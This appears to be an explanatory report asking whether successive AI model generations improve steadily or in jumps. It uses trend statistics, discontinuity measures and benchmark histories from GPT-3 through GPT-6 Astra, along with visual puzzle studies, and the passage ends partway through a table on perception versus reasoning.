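# Is progress between generations of language and vision-language models steady or does it come in jumps?

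## What would count as a steady trend, a jump or a faster trend

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and it can use this skill to answer questions, write software or work through a proof. A vision-language model takes images as well as text as input. Developers release these models in families that share a name, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. A generation is a release that its developer numbers or names as a new main version of the family, as with GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6. Developers choose the numbers themselves, and no outside rule sets how much better a model must be to get a new one.

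Many charts of AI progress are nearly straight lines, although companies tend to announce each generation as a leap. The difference matters to forecasters because the easiest way to predict the next model is to extend the recent line, which fails if progress comes in jumps. It also matters to anyone who has to prepare for that model. The French AI safety centre CeSIA points out in its textbook that continuous progress gives more warning of new capabilities and more chance to put safety measures in place.

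Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. The frontier is the best score that any model has reached up to a given date. If one developer releases a generation every two years and rivals release models in between, that developer's family improves in large steps while the frontier rises in smaller ones on the same benchmark. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, covers both families and the frontier. One version of its data keeps only the models that beat every earlier release, and another keeps the mainline numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

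Reasoning models come up in nearly every dispute about the pace of progress. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for good answers), to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. The first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI warns that the line between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not perfectly clean, since within the same few months developers also began to spend more computation on each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning. A change in the trend around that time could therefore have several causes.

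### Four patterns on a chart

The invented figures below show some measure of ability over time. Three of the four series rise by 10 points a year until year 3 and then diverge. The fourth speeds up from the start.

| Year | Constant rate | Level shift | Change of slope | Smooth acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
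| 4 | 40 | 55 | 50 | 48 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| 6 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 96 |

Progress at a constant rate makes a straight line when plotted against time. A model that arrives after a longer wait should then bring a bigger gain, so the gains can differ from one model to the next.

A level shift, or jump, is a one-off rise above the old trend line. Here the series rises by 15 points and then runs parallel to the old line. With a change of slope, the series gradually moves away from the old line, and the gap grows from zero to 10 points, then 20, then 30. Epoch AI reports a change of slope in its Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, whose best value grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The two can also occur together, when a series jumps and then climbs at a new rate.

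Smooth acceleration has no turning point. The yearly gains in the last column are 6, 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26, and no single year accounts for the acceleration. Many formulas produce such a curve. Epoch AI tried several, including a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. These curves can look almost identical over a short stretch of past data, even though they imply very different futures.

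Statisticians in public health have a standard way to separate a jump from a bend, which they use to judge, for instance, whether a new policy changed a hospital's infection rate. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, write it as

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

where Y is the outcome at time t, T is the moment of the interruption, D is 0 before that moment and 1 after it, and ε is noise. The starting level is β₀ and the old slope is β₁. The size of the jump is β₂, and β₃ is the amount by which the slope changes. In the table the level-shift column has β₂ = 15 and β₃ = 0, and the change-of-slope column has β₂ = 0 and β₃ = 10. The analyst extends the old line past T as an estimate of what would have happened without the interruption, and compares the later data with it.

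In the table, the level shift is at 55 in year 4 and the change of slope is at 50. A single release above the old line could therefore reflect either a level shift or a change of slope, and only later releases can show which. The last two columns never differ by more than 6 points, so moderate noise in the scores would hide the difference.

Different statistical methods can also give different answers about whether a trend changed. When Turner and colleagues re-analysed 190 published series with six common methods, pairs of methods gave different answers about whether a change was statistically significant in 4 to 25% of comparisons. One reason is that neighbouring points in a series tend to be similar, which makes simple regression understate the uncertainty. The same problem may affect AI trends, because successive models share much of their design. The median series in that collection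 had 41 points, whereas Epoch AI had to begin some of its fits with four or five.

### Jumps in years of progress

A jump of 15 points could be trivial or enormous, depending on how fast the measure was moving before. The research group AI Impacts needed a common unit for such cases when Katja Grace and colleagues went through the history of technology to find out how often progress breaks from its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept extending until 2020, expresses each jump as the number of years by which it came early:

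size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ previous yearly rate − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the invention is a 95-year discontinuity. By the same calculation, the level shift in the table above is a 1.5-year discontinuity (25 points at 10 a year is 2.5 years, less the one year that passed).

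The subtraction at the end matters a good deal for model generations. If a model family's scores have been rising by 10 points a year, and a new version comes out two years after the old one and scores 20 points higher, the discontinuity is zero, even if the difference feels large to someone who switches directly from one to the other.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It also calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it. One discontinuity that was both large and robust was in the highest temperature at which a material is known to superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*,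 the record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin (K) a year and stood at 35 K in 1986. In 1987 a new ceramic compound raised it to 93 K. That 58 K increase would have taken about 141 years at the old rate, so subtracting the year that had passed gives a discontinuity of 140 years. The record then kept rising by 5.7 K a year, about fourteen times as fast as before, so this was both a jump and a change to a faster trend.

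Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, but only ten events that were both large and robust. The researchers had picked trends that they thought likely to contain jumps, and they treat their figures as a loose upper bound. Two of the trends were about AI, and neither contained a ten-year discontinuity. In chess, the yearly ratings of the best program rose without one from 1984 to 2018. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the most visible step, in 2007, at a bit over five years (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas). In image recognition, AlexNet, the neural network famous for its result in a 2012 contest, was not a ten-year discontinuity either, but the earlier trend consisted of only two years of results.

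A ten-year discontinuity is a very high bar for today's models. OpenAI released the first GPT in 2018, so at a constant rate of progress, a single release would have to improve more than the whole GPT series has since then. The same arithmetic works well enough for these models, but months are a more sensible unit than years when releases are only months apart.

The measure does not capture smooth acceleration. If AI systems began to speed up AI research, each step would come only a little faster than the last, so AI Impacts says that such a feedback loop "would not strictly be a discontinuity", even if it became fast enough to feel like one.

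The method also requires judgment about the earlier trend. AI Impacts normally assumes a straight line or an exponential. After one surprising point it keeps the old rate as its best guess, and it switches to a faster rate only after a second. These choices can determine the result. AI Impacts found that the steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of the earlier trend in ship size if that trend was exponential, and 11 or 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities under the usual assumption and none under a hyperbola.

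### Why the scale matters

With AI models there is a further complication, since ability is not something that anyone can read off directly the way a shipwright reads off tonnage. What testers have is a percentage, and a percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect the two with a simple formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, along an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The curve flattens far below that point, where almost every task is too hard, and far above it, where almost every task is easy. Ho and colleagues chose this shape partly because real benchmark scores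 tend to follow a roughly S-shaped curve over time and as developers use more computing power.

Take five successive models whose ability rises in perfectly even steps, from −4 to 4, and give all of them the same three tests.

| Ability C | Ordinary test (D = 0, α = 1) | Harder test (D = 4, α = 1) | Sharper test (D = 0, α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| −2 | 12% | under 1% | 2% |
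| 0 | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 98% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | nearly 100% |

On the ordinary test the gains are about 10, 38, 38 and 10 points. Someone who followed only that chart would report a leap in the middle and a stall at the end, although the models improved by the same amount every time. The harder test gives the opposite impression for the last two models, which seem to be taking off. On the sharper one nearly all the progress happens in two steps. (A related effect is one proposed explanation of emergent abilities, skills that are near chance level in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones.)

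It is possible to run the formula backwards and recover ability from a score:

C − D = (1/α) ln(s/(1 − s))

where s is the score as a fraction. On the ordinary test this makes the step from 88% to 98% equal to the step from 12% to 50%, which is less odd than it sounds, given that the share of wrong answers falls from 12% to 2%. But the conversion becomes fragile near the ends. Going from 98% to 99% counts for some seventeen times as much ability as going from 50% to 51%, so one badly written question can move a top model a long way. That is the practical problem with saturation, the state of a benchmark on which the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Real tests also depart from the ideal curve. Pure guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in the answer key can hold even a perfect model below 100%.

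The even steps in the example were also built into it, whereas with real models C is an estimate and its spacing depends on the curve that the analyst assumed. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and that they use one for simplicity. A different S-shaped curve could rank the same models in the same order but put different distances between them, turning a straight line into a slightly bent one or the reverse. A claim that one model is better than another is therefore much better supported than a claim that this generation's gain was twice the last one's.

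## Successive model families on the same reasoning and coding tests

The most direct way to measure the gap between two generations is to give both models the same test and subtract one score from the other. Developers do this in almost every release announcement. It works well enough for releases a few months apart, but it is hard to find a test that suits models released several years apart, because the newer model often gets nearly everything right on tests where the older one got a meaningful score.

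### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, several newspapers and magazines took it as a sign that progress was slowing. *New Scientist* wrote that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, disputes that progress is slowing and names the two benchmarks the magazine's reporter had in mind. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 scored only a few points higher. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

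After GPT-4, scores could rise by at most 14 points on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval, so GPT-5 could not have matched the earlier leap even with perfect scores. It still cut the failure rate on HumanEval by four fifths.

Epoch AI made the same comparison but used different tests for each generation. It looked for benchmarks that people in AI widely cited in the years between the two releases, especially ones the earlier model struggled with. For GPT-4 to GPT-5, these included GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. In Epoch AI's own tests, GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-5 scored 85%. That 54-point gain is larger than GPT-4's 42-point gain on MMLU, and Epoch AI concluded that both generations had brought dramatic improvements.

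But this way of choosing tests is itself a major reason the gains are large. On the S-shaped curve from the previous section, the same improvement can add 76 points on a test of medium difficulty and only about 12 on one that is much harder or much easier. Tests that the old model failed and that people were still discussing when the new one came out tend to be of the first kind. GPT-4 and GPT-5 could both show gains of this size even if one had improved twice as much as the other. Epoch AI itself calls the comparison difficult and subjective, and warns that equal percentage-point gains are not equally hard to achieve.

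A second problem is that testers can't always go back to old models. Epoch AI had no scores on these three tests for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It used a June 2023 update for two of them and an April 2024 version for the mock AIME, so the true gains may be somewhat larger. Results also vary with the tester. OpenAI puts GPT-4's GPQA score at 39%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*, while Epoch AI puts it at 31%. Guessing would score about 25%, so GPT-4 was slightly better than chance by Epoch AI's figure and clearly better by OpenAI's.

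The time horizon, a measure developed by the research organisation METR, covers all three generations. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, and it has no ceiling at 100%. Epoch AI reports that it grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second increase was smaller but slightly faster, since the first took 34 months and the second 29, which works out to a doubling every 6.6 months and then every 6.2 months.

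### Fifty-two benchmarks in three families

The results of comparing three models from one company might depend heavily on which models were compared. Deveci and Ataman (2025) made a much broader comparison in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, using the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models on 52 benchmarks up to August 2025. They sorted the benchmarks into seven types: commonsense and logic, mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension, programming, reasoning with images, and a mixed group that includes tool use, factual accuracy and following instructions. For each benchmark, they checked whether any model had reached 80%.

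Models had passed that mark on 27 of the 52 benchmarks, most of which tested commonsense, mathematics, general knowledge or reading. Programming and the mixed group were harder, with few scores above 80%. The 25 remaining benchmarks were mostly recent, with 60% dating from 2025, 32% from 2024, and only two from earlier years.

A model that improved on one test usually improved on others of the same type, such as mathematics, though by different amounts. This is some evidence that new models really do improve across a whole area of skill. But Deveci and Ataman found that scores often fell again on a harder test in the same area, and they could not tell whether this was because the new questions were more difficult or because models had seen the old ones in training.

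They also noticed that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. In their announcements, developers therefore keep moving to tests with plenty of room for improvement, the same selection that Epoch AI made on purpose. This helps explain why every generation can look like a leap in its own launch material while scores on any one test level off.

The study does not estimate the rate of progress, and it puts small, cheap models in the same sequence as large ones, so a lower score from one model to the next may only mean that the second was smaller. It predicted that models would pass many of the remaining benchmarks within one or two years. This has held up well on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 scored 25% on the main part of FrontierMath in Epoch AI's tests, and a year later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the most difficult tier.

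### Releases between the generations

The comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5 also leaves out the models released between them. The table below lists each model that set a new record in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores, followed by GPT-5. Where Epoch AI ran a model more than once, the table shows the best result.

| Release | Model | Score | Change from previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 31% | |
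| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 35% | +4 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 42% | +7 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 47% | +5 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 49% | +2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | +5 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 62% | +8 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 77% | +15 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | +3 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | +4 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (update) | 85% | +1 |
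| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87% | +2 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 85% | −2 |

GPT-5 scored 54 points higher than GPT-4, but it did not improve on the best model already available in August 2025, xAI's Grok 4, which was slightly ahead. These two comparisons explain much of the disagreement about GPT-5. The one step that stands out in the table is o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI did not number as a new GPT generation.

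On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 held first place for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest after GPT-4's was o1's, at just over three months.

Some of those changes of leader may be noise. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an index score of 144.6 in March 2025 and o3 has 147.1 in April, but their 90% confidence intervals overlap (142.6 to 147.3 and 145.3 to 148.5). When steps are this small, the order of two neighbouring models can be uncertain even if scores have clearly risen over a year.

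The frequency of releases also depends on what companies choose to publish and what they call it. Obsolete argues that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, the reasoning model it announced in December 2024, and that the name would probably have suited o3 better. The same models would then have produced a much larger leap between generations, eight months earlier.

### FrontierMath and SWE-bench

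Scores from several dates on a single test show how a large gain was spread over time. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI published in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. The best score was 48% in May 2026 and 97.6% in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

The 43-point gain in ten months and the 50-point gain in the next four are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems in June 2026 and the last score comes from the corrected version. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gives scores for several other recent models on that version: 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous flagship) and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5. Much of the rise from 48% to 97.6% therefore came from models before GPT-6 Astra, from the corrections, or from both. The corrected tier has only 43 problems,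 and GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is about six of them.

SWE-bench is a good test of practical programming. Each task gives the model the code of a real software project and a description of a fault that someone reported in it, and the model must write a repair that passes the project's tests. In October 2023 the best model was Claude 2, which solved 1.96% of the tasks. Most later results are on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that programmers had checked. Anthropic has published these scores for its own models:

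| Release | Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 22% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (update) | 49% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |

Up to May 2025, each release came three or four months after the last and added between 10 and 16 points, which is very steady for benchmark results. The largest of these four gains came from an update that kept its old name, and the smallest came with the move from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4. After that the gains shrank, even on the log-odds scale from the previous section, so the S-curve alone does not explain the slowdown, although faults in the benchmark could.

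OpenAI's models followed a similar path in late 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives 76.3% for GPT-5.1 and 80% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four weeks later.

Comparisons with older models depend heavily on the harness, the software used to run the model on a test. Obsolete compares GPT-4 Turbo's 2.8% on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5's 65%. The 2.8% comes from a simple harness, where a search program selected some files and the model wrote a fix in one attempt. GPT-4 Turbo solved 22.4% with a harness that let it open files and run commands. GPT-5's score also comes from this kind of harness, so about 20 of the 62 points between the two models may be due to the better harness.

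### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 preview

The best-known candidate for a jump on any reasoning test is on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that the researcher François Chollet designed to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. Most people find the tasks fairly easy, but language models did very badly for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

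In December 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities". The forecaster Peter Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that the demonstration was shocking and the results were well beyond what people had expected.

The gap between GPT-4o's 5% and the o3 preview's 75.7% on this test is not enough to show whether the jump was a discontinuity. That also depends on the earlier rate of progress, and the answer changes almost completely with the rate chosen. From GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the score rose by 5 points in four years, or 1.25 points a year. At that rate, the o3 preview was about 56 years early, far above the ten-year threshold AI Impacts uses for a discontinuity. But OpenAI's o1-preview had already scored 18% in September 2024. At the rate from GPT-4o to o1-preview, about 13 points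 in four months, the o3 preview was a little over one year early.

Neither rate is very convincing. The newer rate is based on two points four months apart, which is too little to show a trend, and the older rate comes from the flat bottom of the S-curve. AI Impacts' rule of keeping the old rate after a single surprise would favour the larger estimate, but AI Impacts meant it for measures such as ship tonnage that have no such floor.

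The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also weaker than the preview it had demonstrated, scoring 53% on the benchmark at its medium setting. It was a different model that used less computation for each answer, and OpenAI had trained the preview on part of the benchmark's public practice tasks. On FrontierMath, OpenAI reported about 25% for the preview, while Epoch AI measured 10% for the released model.

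Cost makes the step look smaller still. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, estimated that the higher of the preview's two scores cost about $4,500 per task. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than $12 per task. Nearly all the progress in the best ARC-AGI-1 score at any price came in December 2024, but progress at a few dollars per task took most of the following year. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 had both reached 98.5%, according to OpenAI, and the test could no longer distinguish between the leading models.

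### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize published a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The grids look much the same, but the rules are more complicated and often interact. Scores rose from near zero to nearly full marks in 17 months, and models released during that time had scores in between.

| Release | Model | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | about 3% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% |
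| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 16% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 17.6% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

GPT-5 scored about 10% on this test in August 2025, so the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 comes to 85 points. Yet no model in the table beat the one before it by more than 16 points. The list is also incomplete, since it leaves out slower and more expensive versions of several models, and adding them would only divide the climb further. GPT-6 Astra, the release with the new number, contributed the last 2.5 points. (On the newer ARC-AGI-3 its score is 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.)

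The climb was uneven, though. From July to mid-November 2025 the best score in the table hardly moved, and within the next month it tripled. The Decoder described GPT-5.2's result as the most dramatic part of that release, because GPT-5.1 had scored 17.6% only four weeks earlier. But by the time GPT-5.2 came out, Google and Anthropic had covered more than half the distance between those two scores. Since three companies made large gains within a few weeks of each other, the cause was more likely something they had in common, such as similar training methods or more attention to this kind of puzzle, than a breakthrough in any single model.

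### Uneven gains within one release

Gains between consecutive models in the same family can vary widely from test to test, and occasionally the newer model scores worse. On the research questions in FrontierScience, a science benchmark that OpenAI published in late 2025, GPT-5 scored 25% and the later GPT-5.1 about 19%, as The Decoder reports. GPT-5.2 only matched GPT-5 on those questions, although it tripled GPT-5.1's score on ARC-AGI-2.

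GPT-6 Astra is a useful case because OpenAI presented it as the start of a new generation. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The scores below are from OpenAI's own announcement. Claude Fable 5.1 is a rival model that Anthropic released two days before Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
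|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

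GPT-6 Astra scored 42 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on one test and 1.4 points higher on another. The gain on GPQA Diamond was small because GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 94.6%, but the gain on DeepSWE was also small despite plenty of room for improvement. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra gained 20.6 points, about fifteen times its gain on DeepSWE, but it led Claude Fable 5.1 by only 2.1 points. In the last row, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-6 Astra barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and was behind Anthropic's model.

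OpenAI chose these tests and ran its own models on them, and each figure is a model's best result at any effort setting. This would tend to make a new release look better, so the nearly flat results are more informative than the large gains.

OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains of 9 points on Terminal-Bench Science, 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks with many steps) and 6.2 on GDPval v2, an internal test of long projects in fields such as consulting and finance. GPT-6 Astra had gained 5.7 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam, so on that test an update within the GPT-6 family brought nearly as large an improvement as the change from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

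Artificial Analysis, which compiles the index in the table above, runs its own evaluations. Its article on the GPT-6.2 models (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, with particular strength in science and factual knowledge, but did not improve on the company's Coding Agent Index. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model that OpenAI released on the same day, scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on the coding index, mainly because it left out key facts more often when answering questions about code.

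So the update gained more on the Intelligence Index than the new generation had, 5 points against 0.3. Artificial Analysis revised the index between the two measurements, so the comparison is only rough. It does fit the other evidence that a model's version number poorly predicts the size of its gain.

Comparisons with rivals need the same care. OpenAI also claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Claude Fable 5.2's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a substitute model was used. If those nine tasks were unusually hard or easy, part of the gap could come from the difference in tasks.

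Much of the improvement in GPT-6.2 was in cost, which test scores don't show. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench Science at less than a third of the cost. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task. Customers who cared only about the best coding results still had little reason to switch in November.

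## Successive model families on tests of vision

To answer a question about a picture, a model has to recognize what the picture shows and then reason from it to an answer. In a geometry problem, it might make an error of perception, such as misreading which lines meet at a point, or it might read the figure correctly and make an error of reasoning in the proof. The tests in the previous section are mostly in text, so they reveal little about errors of perception. If vision improves more slowly than reasoning, or at different times, a generation that does much better on text tests may be only slightly better at reading charts or using a screen.

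### Picture puzzles from GPT-4 Turbo to o4-mini

The scores of OpenAI's reasoning models rose suddenly on ARC-AGI-1, which raised the question of whether the models had improved as much with images. In *The Jumping Reasoning Curve?*, Toh, Chia and colleagues (2025) gave the same 3,800 picture puzzles to four of OpenAI's GPT models and three of its reasoning models, o1, o3 and o4-mini. Each reasoning model ran at low, medium and high effort.

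The puzzles come from two sets. PuzzleVQA has 2,000 puzzles about patterns in colours, numbers, shapes and sizes. Four of its ten categories involve one of these properties and six combine two. A simple size puzzle might show a ring of alternating small and large circles with one missing, and ask for the size of the missing circle. AlgoPuzzleVQA has 1,800 puzzles of 18 types, which require the solver to follow a procedure as well as interpret the picture. They include mazes, the Tower of Hanoi and the water-jug problem, where the solver must measure out an amount of water by pouring it between jugs of different sizes.

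Both sets were originally multiple choice. Toh and colleagues added a version in which the model gave its own answer and GPT-4o marked it. They checked 200 of the marks by hand and found 99% correct. The table shows the average scores, with the reasoning models at high effort.

| Release | Model | PuzzleVQA, multiple choice | PuzzleVQA, open answer | AlgoPuzzleVQA, multiple choice | AlgoPuzzleVQA, open answer |
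|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 53.0% | 38.5% | 25.4% | 16.5% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 57.8% | 46.8% | 30.9% | 23.1% |
| December 2024 | o1 | 78.9% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 32.2% |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 74.2% | 63.6% | 35.9% | 26.1% |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 60.5% | 37.1% | 28.6% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 84.0% | 77.6% | 62.3% | 42.8% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 85.7% | 80.3% | 65.4% | 45.1% |

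Toh and colleagues' claim that the reasoning models beat the GPT models by a huge margin is fair for o3 and o4-mini but too strong for o1. On PuzzleVQA with open answers, GPT-4.5 gained 16.8 points over GPT-4o, close to o1's 19.4, and scored slightly higher than o1 did at low effort. The gap was much larger on multiple-choice AlgoPuzzleVQA, where GPT-4.5 gained 5 points and o1 gained 23.5. Training in reasoning therefore seems to have mattered most for puzzles that need a procedure, while models could get much better at spotting visual patterns without it.

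The open-answer scores on PuzzleVQA look more like a change in the rate of progress from o1 onwards than a one-off jump. They rose by about 1.4 points a month from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, 2.8 from GPT-4o to o1, and 2.9 from o1 to o3. After a one-off jump, the last rate should have fallen back towards the first. But there are only three intervals, and the rates would be different if GPT-4.5 were treated as the successor to GPT-4o.

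On AlgoPuzzleVQA, o1's average depends heavily on two of the 18 puzzle types, Number Slide and Map Colour. With open answers, o1 scored 23% on Number Slide at medium effort and 71% at high effort, while o3 scored only 28%. On Map Colour, o1 scored 0% at medium effort and 21% at high effort, and o3 scored 1%. These two types account for all of the improvement in o1's open-answer average between medium and high effort. Without them, the gain from o1 to o3, the second reasoning model, was about 16 points, compared with about 8 from GPT-4o to o1.

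More reasoning effort usually raised scores, but by varying amounts. Going from low to high effort added 2.6 points to o3's open-answer score on PuzzleVQA and 9.5 to o4-mini's. o1 scored about a point lower at high effort than at medium, a difference within the noise on 2,000 puzzles. Even at low effort, o3 scored 75%, well above o1's best result, so its lead can't come only from reasoning for longer. Customers pay for the intermediate text that reasoning models write, and Toh and colleagues warn that such evaluations can quickly become expensive, especially with o1.

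The averages also hide very different trends on individual puzzles. Models improved from 43% to 97% on calendar puzzles with open answers, but GPT-4 Turbo and o4-mini both scored 16% on mazes, and no model in between did much better. The answer format can matter even more than the choice of puzzle. On the clock puzzles, where the model has to read the time from a picture, the multiple-choice score rose from 14% for GPT-4o to 81% for o1 and 98% for o3. With open answers the same models scored 3%, 6% and 25%, so o1's large gain appeared only in the multiple-choice version. A model may be able to rule out the wrong options from a rough look at the hands, but it has to read them exactly to give the time unaided.

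### Separating perception from reasoning

Toh and colleagues repeated the open-answer PuzzleVQA test with extra help in the prompt to determine whether models misread the picture or failed to find the pattern. In the first repetition, the model received the picture and a correct description of it. In the second, it also received an explanation of the pattern. If a model fails with the picture alone but succeeds once it has the description, its problem was probably perception.

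| Model | Picture alone | With description | With description and pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38.5% | 68.7% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 70.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 63.6% | 80.2% | 92.5% |
| o1 (high) | 66.2% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| o3 (high) | 77.6% | 89.3% | 95.1% |
| o4-mini (high) | 80.3% | 90.0% | 94.2% |

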